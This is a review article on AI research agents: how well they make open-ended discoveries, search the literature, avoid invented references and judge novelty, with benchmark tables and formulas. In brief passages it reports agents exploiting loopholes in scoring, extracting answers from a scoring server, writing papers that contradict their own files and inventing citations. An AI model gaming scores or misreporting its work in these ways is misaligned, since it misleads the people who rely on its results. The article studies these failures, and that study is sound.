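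The agents also repeated the TabPFN agent's mistake of treating a statistically non-significant result as proof that there was no effect. They did this in 68% of the 552 abstracts where they reported such a result. Maier concludes that the agents were good at checking numbers and code but much worse at judging what the numbers meant.

Even checking worked well only when the agents ran code. Referees at a journal the agents founded read only the text of each paper. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 deliberately broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. In another test, an agent turned 276 referee criticisms into programs and ran them on the stored data. The results overturned the paper's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major and 24 of the 120 minor ones.

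In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores converged on ideas that scored well early, and sharing information did not make their ideas more varied. Sharing had helped AIRA2 and AutoScientists on tasks with a reliable score, because an idea that scores well early on such tasks is usually worth building on.

Agents rarely invent anything on measurable tasks either. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions to AI development tasks, each with a score to improve. Only three (1.2%) counted as novel after manual review. When agents departed from standard techniques, they were more likely to exploit a loophole in the scoring than to find a new approach that worked. The lack of new methods in Prime Intellect's speedrun was therefore not unique to that contest. Agents can still make progress on measurable tasks by using existing ideas.

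### Can a better environment help?

The most encouraging results on open questions come from Station, a system in which several agents choose their own directions, run experiments and read each other's papers. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave the agents the questions from three papers selected for talks at ICLR, but withheld the findings. Six agents, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each question without internet access.

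Du and Chung divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts before the runs began. A part counted as rediscovered if the agents' final report included much the same finding and evidence for it.

| Question | Station | Codex | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing network make internal plans? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple mathematical structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
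| How do recurrent networks remember and forget over time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

Two additions to Station are meant to keep agents from giving up on difficult ideas. A supervisor agent makes each of the others propose a direction and commit to it for a minimum period. At regular intervals, the agents also have to stop and consider whether a human researcher would find their work important. Without these additions, the result on the first question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. That is still far above the other systems, so most of Station's advantage must have other causes, such as its mix of models.

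The agents did best at detecting that something exists and worst at explaining it. They found signs of planning inside the game-playing network but missed the original paper's discovery that it plans both forwards and backwards. Their results were poorest on the third question, where they had the most freedom. They tended to improve the network's memory, which they had a metric for, and neglected the question of how the network forgets.

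A rediscovery score doesn't directly measure the ability to do new research. It has no penalty for wrong or dull findings, and Du and Chung report that agents put considerable effort into directions human researchers find uninteresting. The models may also have seen some of the papers in training, especially the one behind the first question, which appeared at ICLR 2025. Memory can't explain the whole result, since the other systems used the same models and did much worse. On two further questions without a reference paper, some of Station's findings closely matched work that human researchers had published after the models' training data ended. That is good evidence of real discovery, though these findings were not new.

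### Papers that look better than they are

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) tested how far general-purpose agents get with very little guidance. In its set-up, ResearchArena, three agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, for about nine dollars a paper. None of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

An automated reviewer that saw only the text rated the papers much more favorably, giving Claude Code's an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to ICLR 2025 (5.42). The scores fell when AI reviewers could also read the code and logs.

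| Agent | Score from text alone | Score with code and logs | Papers that contradict their own files | Papers with too few experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 26% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 82% |

More computing power did not help Codex. When it repeated eight of the topics on eight H100 GPUs instead of one smaller GPU, its average score with code and logs fell from 4.51 to 4.26. All three agents tended to compare their methods with old baselines, even when their literature sections mentioned newer ones.

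The text-only reviewer was the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which the agents in the shadow evaluations also consulted and trusted too much. When Zhang and colleagues ran it on 200 human-written papers, its average score was only 0.25 points higher for accepted papers than for rejected ones (5.59 versus 5.34). The gap in human reviewers' scores was 1.52 points.

The strongest opposing claim comes from Pfister, who reports that Google's ScientistTwo beat the best human result on 86 of 107 research problems and that its papers outscore accepted conference papers. The Stanford reviewer gave ScientistTwo's papers 5.7, but it barely distinguishes accepted papers from rejected ones, so the score is weak evidence of research quality. The 86 improvements are better evidence, but each of those problems came with a published result to beat, so they show what the system can do with a measurable goal.

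In all of these studies, people still chose the question or at least the topic. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave an agent only a broad area, societal problems that can be studied with open data. The agent, based on GPT-6.1 Sol, chose its own question, did the research on a laptop and revised its paper after another model had rerun the study. Fujimura reports all five runs, not just the best. AI reviewers judged the papers at or near workshop level but rated their novelty low.

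The 13 trial runs before these five show how easily the choice of question goes wrong. In one, the area was computer science and the agent had limited storage and computing time. Seven of its 15 candidate questions were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data, so the agent seems to have based them on its own working conditions. Seven of the 15 also repeated candidates from the previous run, which the agent could not see. Changing a sentence or two about the area in the instructions shifted the candidates markedly, which suggests that whoever writes the instructions still strongly influences what an autonomous agent investigates.

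### Why mathematics looks so different

These results seem hard to reconcile with what AI did in mathematics and algorithms in autumn 2026. Working with Claude, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and released the proof in November. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

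The same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm makes no random choices and runs in time proportional to the size of the network, a combination computer scientists had tried to achieve for decades. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result.

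So current models can have important new ideas. Somebody had already stated each of these problems precisely enough to settle what would count as an answer, and experts knew the problems were unsolved. The agents in the shadow evaluations also received a question, but it left open which experiments would be convincing and what would make the result worth publishing.

The answers could also be checked. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that a program can often verify a candidate solution in mathematics immediately and at almost no cost, so a system can generate and test many of them. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question. Much of machine learning lies in between, because an experiment may take only hours but someone has to interpret the results.

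A reliable check also prevents the mistake that ruined the TabPFN paper, which was to present failed attempts as a finding. An agent can do this in an experimental paper, but no proof checker would accept six failed proofs as evidence that a theorem is false.

Novelty is also easier to establish for an open mathematical problem. If experts have tried to solve it for decades and know that it is still unsolved, a correct solution is almost certainly new, and little literature search remains to be done. More searching is needed for a problem like TabPFN, because a correct solution may have been published years ago under another name.

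People still have work to do after a computer has checked a proof. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, reports that mathematicians are organizing to extract a readable proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis from a computer-checked version that nobody yet understands. Torres also notes that the theorem in the text of an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication differs from the statement in Lean. The computer verifies only the statement it was given, so someone has to make sure that statement is the intended one.

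### Does faster AI progress need open-ended research?

Forecasts of explosive AI progress assume that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves. If that requires open-ended research, the weaknesses described here are a serious obstacle. If it mostly requires better scores on measurable goals, such as a lower loss for the same computing power, agents are already good at much of the work.

Kirgis and colleagues concede that their results may not settle this, because AI development might speed up greatly without full automation of open-ended work, or the skills they tested might not be the ones that limit its pace. But they note that people who expect rapid self-improvement also point to open-ended ability. Anthropic, for example, has cited Claude's rising success rate in "open-ended" programming sessions, as judged by a language model.

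A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let f be the share of research work that agents can speed up, and k the factor by which they speed it up. If people do the rest at the same pace as before, research as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose that agents make 80% of the work ten times faster. Research then becomes about 3.6 times faster. Even if agents did that 80% instantly, the factor could not exceed 5, because people would still need the same time for the remaining 20%. With f at 50%, the limit is 2. (Programmers know this formula as Amdahl's law, which describes the gain from running part of a program in parallel.)

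On this view, agents' weakness at open-ended research limits how much they speed up research, but the speedup could still be large. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has doubled is consistent with that weakness, because people at the company still choose the goals.

The limit may be less firm than the formula suggests, because f can grow. Researchers can turn an open question into a measurable one, as Wen and colleagues did when they reduced the problem of supervising stronger models to a single score. Cheap experiments can also partly replace good judgment, because a laboratory that can try a hundred directions has less need to pick the right one in advance.

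However, somebody has to choose the measure, which is itself an open-ended task. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before, but it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in a more open-ended research task. When people choose a measure badly, agents can exploit it, as they did when they extracted answers from Wen and colleagues' scoring server.

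A newer model showed a similar imbalance. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 improved substantially over Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based largely on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

The evidence is therefore stronger against full automation with the models tested so far than against faster progress with people in charge. How much faster depends largely on f, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how work at leading AI companies is split between open-ended research and improvement on well-defined goals.

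## How do agents search for related work, and what do they miss?

An agent can show that an idea is old by finding one earlier paper that contains it. Finding no such paper is much weaker evidence that the idea is new, because the agent may have missed one. In a 2026 test, the strongest model found about two-thirds of the relevant papers. Agents can miss papers at every step of a search, from wording the queries to deciding when to stop.

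### From an idea to a list of candidates

The agent first turns its idea into queries. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure. A language model extracts keywords from the idea and makes up titles that a paper about it might have, and the system sends these to Semantic Scholar. It also submits the whole idea to a service that searches papers for similar passages of about 500 words.

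Keyword searches miss earlier work that describes the same idea in different words. In 1994 the medical researcher Mary Tai published a method for calculating the area under a glucose curve. It was the trapezoidal rule, which mathematicians had known for centuries, but a search for glucose terms would not have led to a calculus textbook.

Some models also write better queries than others. *ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng et al., 2026) gave several models the same search tools and database of computer science papers. GPT-5.6 Sol used short queries, averaging three words, and tried many wordings. It found 17 papers per search that it had not yet seen. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged five words per query and found 7 new papers per search.

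Requests that exclude a topic are especially difficult for search agents. One request in the same study was for papers on remote replication but not local replication. Three specialized search agents treated the excluded topic as a keyword, and none found any of the eight relevant papers. Novelty searches often have this form, because their purpose is to find out whether anyone has used a method without one of its usual components.

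The queries then go to an index or a web search engine, which can only return what it contains. New papers take time to appear there. According to Pan and colleagues, the preprint server arXiv received 284,162 submissions in 2025, or about 780 a day. At that rate, more than 5,000 papers may come out during a week-long session, and a search on the first day could not have found them.

Paywalls may also cause gaps. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) discusses Poe and Dryer's observation that literature reviews written by AI cited a few classics from the 1980s and early 1990s and many papers published since 2023, but little from the years between. Poe and Dryer blame publishers' access restrictions, but a preference for famous and recent work could produce a similar pattern.

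Some methods first appear outside papers. Zimmer and colleagues cite a March 2023 code change for act-order, the column ordering their agent studied in the quantization project. The human record of 2,600 steps in Prime Intellect's speedrun comes from an open pull request, a proposed code change that the maintainers have not yet accepted. An agent that searches only a paper index can find these methods only if a later paper mentions them.

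Next, the system ranks the candidates. It usually converts the idea and each paper into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. If a and b are two embeddings, their cosine similarity is

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Shahid and colleagues keep the 100 papers most similar to the idea. A language model then picks the ten most relevant by comparing their purpose, mechanism, evaluation and field of application with those of the idea. It ranks papers that match on all four first, followed by those that match on application and purpose. This order suits a search for closely related papers, but it may leave out a paper that uses the same mechanism in a different field.

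### Reading, following citations and stopping

Reading every candidate in full is slow, so many agents start with abstracts. *DeepXiv-SDK* (2026) presents a tool that lets an agent see a paper's basic details and a short preview first, then open individual sections only if they seem necessary. In a test of 50 queries, each with one correct paper, it was faster than tools that read full texts and more often ranked the correct paper near the top.

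The drawback is that an agent may never open a paper whose relevant detail is in an appendix. ScholarQuest can't measure how often this happens, because it judges relevance from titles, abstracts and other basic data. Even so, DeepXiv found only 24% of the relevant papers on ScholarQuest, while PaSa found 31%. DeepXiv had outperformed PaSa and other full-text tools in its own test, but that test involved finding one particular paper rather than all the relevant ones.

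The agent can also follow citations backwards, to the papers a candidate cites, and forwards, to the papers that cite it. This helps when the wording differs, because authors who use different terms may still cite each other. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (Sahu, Charlin and Pal, 2026) tested the backward direction on 250 computer science papers from June 2025. A search system received the text of each paper and had to find the works in its reference list. Keyword search alone found less than 20% of them, and following references raised this to more than 80%.

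However, reaching 80% required a list of about 10,000 candidates per paper. Each paper had about 37 references, so about 30 correct ones were scattered among thousands of others. The first 100 candidates contained only 22% of the references, or about eight papers. The system also had the text of a finished paper, while an agent with a new idea may have only a few sentences.

Following citations also misses some related work. A paper from last week has hardly any citations yet, and researchers in different fields who don't know they are working on the same problem rarely cite each other.

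Finally, the agent has to decide when to stop searching. It may stop when new queries return only papers it has already seen, but different wording might still find others. Other systems stop after a fixed number of rounds. According to Shahid and colleagues, The AI Scientist counted an idea as novel if the model had reached no decision by the last round.

### Why an agent can't measure its own recall

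Recall is the share of the relevant papers that a search finds. Precision is the share of the papers found that are relevant. If R is the set of relevant papers and F the set of papers found, then

recall = |R ∩ F| / |R|

precision = |R ∩ F| / |F|

An agent can estimate precision by reading its results, but to calculate recall it would need to know how many relevant papers exist, including those it missed. If it has found ten relevant papers, its recall could be 100% if there are no others, or 10% if there are ninety more.

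It could try to estimate R from two separate searches. Suppose one finds 20 relevant papers, the other finds 25, and 10 appear in both. The second search found half of what the first one found, so it probably found about half of everything, which gives

|R| ≈ (20 · 25) / 10 = 50

Together the two searches found 35 different papers, so their combined recall would be about 70%. (Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake.) But the calculation assumes that the searches are independent. If the same model searches the same index twice, it will tend to find the same easy papers and miss the same hard ones. The extra overlap makes the estimate of R too low, so the agent overestimates its recall.

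Benchmarks avoid this problem by fixing the set of relevant papers in advance. One way is to choose a very narrow subject. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* tests five tools on 102 articles that contain the phrase "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings hot air and thunderstorms to north-western Europe.

Pan and colleagues built their answer sets automatically by running ten versions of each query through three search services, following citations for up to two steps, and having language models judge the results. Human experts checked a sample of the papers that the models had accepted and agreed with 86% of them. But the answer sets leave out any relevant paper that these searches missed, so an agent's true recall is probably lower than its score.

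Other benchmarks use the reference lists of published papers as their standard, but Sahu and colleagues show that these lists are imperfect. A language model rated only 51% of the human authors' references as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86–88% for the best automated lists of the same length. Authors also cited themselves or their co-authors about 2.5 times as often. Many of the low-rated references have a good reason to be there, such as crediting software, and the rater saw only their titles and abstracts. Still, an agent that misses such a reference has not necessarily missed prior art.

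### How much current agents find

*TaxoBench* (2026) is a benchmark of this kind, based on the papers that experts cited in surveys of their fields. The table compares its results with those of Pan and colleagues and of Sahu and colleagues.

| Task | Model or system | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 requests reviewed by researchers (ScholarQuest) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.8% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.5% |
| 1,111 requests (ScholarQuest) | PaperScout, a specialized search agent | 35.2% |
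| | PaSa, a specialized search agent | 30.9% |
| | Google Scholar, one search | 9.6% |
| Papers cited in expert surveys (TaxoBench) | Deep research agent with o3 | 20.9% |
| | Best of three newer agents | 25.1% |
| References of 250 papers (Sahu and colleagues) | Best system, first 1,000 candidates | 51.9% |

Results can't be compared across tasks, but within each task they depend heavily on the model or system used. GPT-5.6 Sol took 64 search steps, compared with 32 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and looked at more than twice as many papers. It found 82% of the relevant papers when the request named a specific setting, such as a dataset, but only 41% when the request limited the scope, for example by excluding a topic.

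The newer agents in TaxoBench raised their recall mainly by listing more papers, so more of their results were irrelevant. This is often worthwhile for a novelty check, because an irrelevant abstract takes little time to read and missing the decisive paper can lead to a false claim of novelty.

In *AstaBench*, an older benchmark, Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) similarly judged that finding papers was "far from 'solved'" even for the best agent they tested, Asta Paper Finder. According to the summary of *AstaBench*, that agent scored more than twice as high as its closest rival on the main search test. Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, built both the agent and the benchmark. The underlying models have improved considerably since then.

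These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a search will find nothing even though earlier work exists. Suppose an agent has a 65% chance of finding any given relevant paper. If exactly one earlier paper contains its idea, the agent will miss it 35% of the time. If three papers do, and the agent's chances of finding each are independent, it will miss all three only about 4% of the time (0.35³ ≈ 0.04). A search is therefore quite good at recognizing an idea that many people have published, but much less reliable when only one group has, especially if that group used unusual terms.

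### Invented and distorted references

An agent can also report papers that do not exist. A language model is trained on so many references that it can easily invent one with plausible authors, a plausible title and a real journal. Errors in references to real papers are harder to notice. The year or the list of authors may be wrong, or the paper may not support the claim it is cited for.

Zimmer and colleagues therefore require the agent to find every reference through a web search before adding it to the bibliography, and to confirm the exact title, all the authors, the year, the place of publication and the identifier. If it can't find the paper, it must not guess. This should remove invented papers and wrong details if the agent follows the rule. The rule does not cover whether the paper supports the claim, which can only be checked by reading the relevant passage.

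Early models often invented references. In a 2023 study in Scientific Reports, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews and checked 636 references. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Of GPT-4's real references, 24% contained substantive errors. Those models wrote from memory, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents that can look papers up.

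Invented references still get into print. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported 100 of them in 51 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, or about 1% of the papers. This is a minimum, because the company counted only the cases it had confirmed. The figure covers papers that people submitted under their own names.

Tools also differ noticeably in how well their sources support the sentences that cite them. In one AstaBench test, agents wrote long answers to research questions. The three best tools scored about 85% or higher, and Bragg and colleagues attribute their lead to the citation part of the score.

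### Searching for proof that an idea is old

*pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes a system that turns a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper, mainly in machine-learning theory. The system's literature agent starts by assuming that the central claim is already known, then looks for evidence of this by using several search services and following citations. It grades each claim as open, partial, known, or equivalent to something known. This task is harder than a simple request for related work, which an agent can satisfy with any ten papers on the topic.

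The fourth grade is useful because a theorem may already exist in a different form, which a search for its exact statement would miss. If a claim is known or equivalent to a known result, the system has to reformulate the contribution or show that the earlier result does not cover it. The system does this before detailed planning, so it need not spend days on an old result.

In an optional mode, three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview by default) search separately and then criticize each other's results. This may uncover papers that a single model would miss, but it raises the typical cost of a whole run from $10–40 to $50–200.

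The sceptical approach is sensible because it makes the agent look for a paper that would refute its claim. But Abdelmoneum and colleagues do not report how many more earlier papers this approach finds than an ordinary search, and they list undetected prior art among the errors that the system cannot rule out. A grade of "known" is also easier to check than a grade of "open", because readers can compare the cited paper with the claim, while "open" means only that the agent found nothing.

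### The Erdős problems in October 2025

Confusion about the word "open" led to public embarrassment for OpenAI. Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand mathematical problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a website that records which have been solved. In October 2025, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney used thousands of GPT-5 queries to search for work on problems that the site listed as open. They announced that they had found solutions to ten and significant partial progress on eleven others.

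GPT-5 found solutions to math problems in papers that mathematicians had already published, but Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that it had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems, all open for decades. Bloom, whose site listed the problems as open, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. He explained that "open" meant only that he personally did not know of a paper with a solution. Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also promoted the result, confirmed that the model had only found solutions in the literature, but said this was valuable in itself because such searches are so hard.

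Bubeck had a point, because the model had found papers unknown to a specialist who tracks these problems. Low recall does little harm in this kind of search, since each solution found is useful even if the model misses others. A mathematician can also read the paper and check that it solves the problem.

The mistake was to assume that a problem listed as open had not been solved. Showing that GPT-5 had discovered a solution would have required establishing that none existed before, but the search had found one. Even for a well-known mathematical problem, being listed as open is weaker evidence than the knowledge of experts who have recently worked on it. AI systems have since produced their own solutions. Zimmer and colleagues mention Aletheia, an agent that resolved several open Erdős problems with minimal human help.

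### When should an agent read the literature?

Zimmer and colleagues tell agents on mathematical projects to search for earlier work before implementing a new method. This can save an agent from spending days on something others have already tried, but the agent may then only produce variations on what it has read.

Prime Intellect suspected that agents in its spring sessions had concentrated too much on other contestants' pull requests, so it gave the August agents no internet access. The August agents seemed slightly more creative without a paper-search tool, but only a few sessions tested this.

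Safdar and Saadeldin saw the opposite effect when they gave their agent access to the literature partway through the project.

| | Before access | After access |
|---|---|---|
| Different papers cited in proposals | 0 | More than 24 |
| New mechanisms introduced | 2 | 8 |
| Average gain per accepted change, without the first big one | 0.29 points | 0.19 points |

The agent's proposals became more varied, but the average gain did not increase. The mechanisms it proposed came from published work and were new to this network. The researchers changed other rules at the same time, so the table does not isolate the effect of reading.

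The agent's preference for well-known papers is a particular problem when it judges novelty, because concurrent work on the same idea is recent and has few citations.

Even without access to the literature, an agent can draw on the many papers it absorbed in training. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent rediscovered several established findings through its own experiments, for example that dividing attention into several parallel "heads" makes the kind of network it was studying worse. Safdar and Saadeldin leave open whether such rediscoveries show real insight or repeat something from the training data. In Prime Intellect's experiment, the models' training data also ended at different dates, so some could draw on papers that were missing from others' training data.

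None of these projects changed only when the agent could search, so the best time to search remains uncertain. A reasonable compromise is to have the agent write down several ideas, then search before it uses GPU time on any of them. Writing the ideas down takes minutes and leaves a record of what the agent proposed before searching. If the session lasts for days and ends with a claim of novelty, the agent should search again at the end, using the terms and papers it came across during the session.

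## Can an automated check tell whether an idea is new?

Once a search has produced a list of earlier papers, most research agents use an automated novelty check to decide whether any of them already contains the idea. The check can discard an idea before the agent uses GPU time on it. The best current checks usually detect a copy of an earlier paper, even a heavily disguised one, if that paper is among those they compare it with. They are much less reliable when the search misses the paper or when the overlap is not a deliberate copy.

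### Four kinds of check

*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys 17 systems that generate research ideas. Most of the novelty checks it describes are of four kinds.

| Kind of check | Example | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Search and verdict | The AI Scientist | A language model searches Semantic Scholar for up to ten rounds, then declares the idea novel or not |
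| Word overlap | AutoResearchClaw | An ordinary program compares the idea's keywords and title with those of earlier papers |
| Originality rating | ResearchAgent | A model rates the idea's originality from 1 to 5 without a new search |
| Claim-by-claim comparison | OpenNovelty | A model extracts one to three contributions and compares each with earlier work |

Checks of the same kind can differ greatly in strictness. CoI-Agent rejects an idea only if an earlier paper is nearly identical, and it passes any idea for which the search returns nothing. AI Researcher, a system by Si and colleagues, compares the idea with the closest papers one at a time and rejects it if any has the same problem and approach. Shahid and colleagues count an idea as new if it differs from every retrieved paper in its purpose, mechanism or evaluation, or if it combines these in a new way. By their definition, applying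 a known method in a new field is enough.

It also matters whether a check passes or rejects an idea when it can't decide if the idea is new. Shahid and colleagues state that The AI Scientist passes such ideas, but they also contradict that statement. Liu and colleagues tested the released check and report that it rejects them.

Some checks cannot stop an idea from going ahead. ResearchAgent uses its rating only to revise the idea, and AutoResearchClaw gives a person a recommendation. The second version of The AI Scientist has no separate check. It searches the literature while refining an idea, and a person then picks which idea to run.

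### The failures of 2025

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) used The AI Scientist with GPT-4o to research ways to make recommender systems use less energy. The system generated ten ideas, and the researchers supplied two more as examples. The system's novelty check labelled all twelve as novel.

One of them was micro-batching for stochastic gradient descent, a well-known technique of training on small portions of data at a time. Another was e-fold cross-validation, a recently published way to save computing time when evaluating a model. The researchers had supplied this idea themselves, knowing it was not new. The AI Scientist then wrote a paper about it without citing the existing papers. Those papers used the same name and were in Semantic Scholar, so different terminology can't explain the omission.

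In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of them using AI Researcher's code. The other 14 were examples that the developers of AI Researcher and The AI Scientist had published to show what their systems could do.

The experts matched 12 of the 50 documents (24%) to earlier work so closely that Gupta and Pruthi call it plagiarism, and the earlier papers' authors confirmed these cases. In seven of the 12, the whole method corresponded step by step to one or two existing papers. The total was 18 including cases where the earlier authors could not be reached. One proposal followed a published method for measuring how certain a language model is of its answers, but called the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". Experts in an earlier study did not notice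 this when they reviewed AI Researcher's proposals, which they rated as more novel on average than proposals by people.

The 24% figure calls for some caution. Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to assume that the documents were copied, and in four cases the researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the similarity score by at least two points on a five-point scale. The study also had no human-written documents for comparison, so it does not show that people copy less.

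A second experiment helps explain why the built-in checks failed. GPT-4o wrote 480 proposals that each deliberately copied one paper. Two models tried to detect the copying, once with the source paper provided and once with only a search tool.

| Model | Detected when given the source | Detected when it had to search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.8% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o | 89.0% | 68.5% |

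Most of the drop in detection came from the search. Assuming the models recognized a paper they had found as reliably as one they were given, Claude's search found the source about 58% of the time and GPT-4o's about 77%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 proposals that Gupta and Pruthi submitted.

Changing even a few of the papers that an automated check reads can reverse its verdict. Shahid and colleagues tested their check on 58 ideas that were not new, and it recognized 90% of them as old. When they removed the final step, in which a language model ranks the candidate papers, the check recognized only 10%, although on average only about two of the ten papers it read had changed. With keyword search alone, it recognized 5%. The test included no new ideas, so it doesn't measure how often the check would wrongly reject one.

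Finding the right papers is not enough if the model then judges them badly. Shahid and colleagues gave several checks the same ten papers for each of 32 ideas and compared the verdicts with those of experts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If pₒ is the share of cases in which two judges agree and pₑ the share expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

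A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. With GPT-4o, The AI Scientist's instructions scored 0.05, AI Researcher's 0.52, and those of Shahid and colleagues 0.59. The last score may be somewhat too high, because the same experts labelled both the test ideas and the examples the check learned from.

### Testing checks with disguised papers

The share of old ideas a novelty check catches means little unless we also know how often it rejects new ones, because a check that rejected every idea would catch all the old ones. Liu and colleagues measured both rates, using 1,060 proposals in four datasets.

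| Dataset | Proposals | Origin | What a good check should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised papers | 400 | 100 papers from ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, each rewritten in four ways | Reject |
| Later-published ideas | 400 | AI-written ideas that researchers went on to publish, at least in part | Pass |
| Disputed contributions | 160 | Conference submissions in which a reviewer said that an earlier paper already contained a contribution | Name the earlier paper |
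| Hybrids | 100 | Later-published ideas with one contribution from an existing paper added | Pass, and name the existing paper |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the disguises from the papers' abstracts. The lightest disguise only recasts finished work as a proposal, and the next also rewords everything. The third gives the work a new motivation, reorders the contributions and drops the method's name. The heaviest starts from a different problem, so that a hurried reader would think the idea was unrelated. For the two heavier disguises, a model confirmed that the core contribution was unchanged.

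All 100 papers appeared after March 2026, too late to be in the training data of the model that judged them. Each check received a disguised proposal and a pool containing the original paper and up to 19 related earlier papers. Liu and colleagues dropped five originals for which they had no related papers, which left 380 disguises. They then repeated the test without the original in the pool. A good check should now pass the proposal, because no paper in the pool contains the idea.

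The later-published ideas came from a set of 3,000 that Sonnet 4.6 wrote starting from 30 papers. Claude Opus 4.6 selected the ideas with at least one contribution that appeared in later papers and none that it found in earlier ones.

The table shows the results for the seven existing checks and for ClaimNov, a new claim-by-claim check by Liu and colleagues. All used Sonnet 4.6 as the judge except AutoResearchClaw, which needs no model.

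| Check | Disguised papers caught (of 380) | Still rejected without the original (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Researcher | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| The AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% |
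| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

AI Researcher had a perfect catch rate, but this means little because the system also rejected almost everything else. AutoResearchClaw compares words, which works only on light disguises. It caught 90 of the 100 lightest in the full set of 400 and none of the other 300.

The results for three of the checks depend on choices Liu and colleagues had to make. ResearchAgent and ScholarEval only produce ratings, so the researchers chose the cut-offs. They also added a pass-or-fail question to version 2 of The AI Scientist. With the best possible cut-off, ScholarEval would have caught 359 disguises, but it would also have rejected 29.5% of the later-published ideas.

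The AI Scientist's check passed all twelve ideas in Beel and colleagues' test but rejected half of the later-published ideas in this one. The two tests used different models and different ways of finding papers, so it is not clear which difference made the check so much stricter.

ClaimNov caught 97% of the disguised proposals and rejected 1.5% of the later-published ideas. CoI-Agent did nearly as well, and the difference between the two checks was not statistically significant once Liu and colleagues accounted for the fact that many of the test proposals share a source.

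### How ClaimNov scores a claim

ClaimNov works in five steps:

1. A small model, GPT-4o mini, extracts the proposal's main claims, usually two or three, and labels each as a problem, a method, a resource or a result.
2. For each claim, a program finds the most similar claims of the same type in earlier papers, normally at least ten.
3. The small model rates from 1 to 5 how fully each earlier claim covers the new one. ClaimNov converts these ratings to match strengths from 0 to 1.
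4. A formula combines the match strengths into one coverage score for the claim.
5. Sonnet 4.6 reads all the claims, matches and ratings, and decides whether a single earlier paper does substantially what the proposal describes.

For the fourth step, let e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on be the match strengths in descending order, and let α be a discount that gives weaker matches less influence. The coverage a and the novelty ν of the claim are

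a = (e₁ + αe₂ + α²e₃ + …) / (1 + α + α² + …)

ν = 1 − a

ClaimNov sets α to 0.5. For a claim with only three matches, of strengths 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, the calculation is

a = (0.75 + 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.25 · 0.25) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 1.0625 / 1.75 ≈ 0.61

so the claim's novelty is about 0.39.

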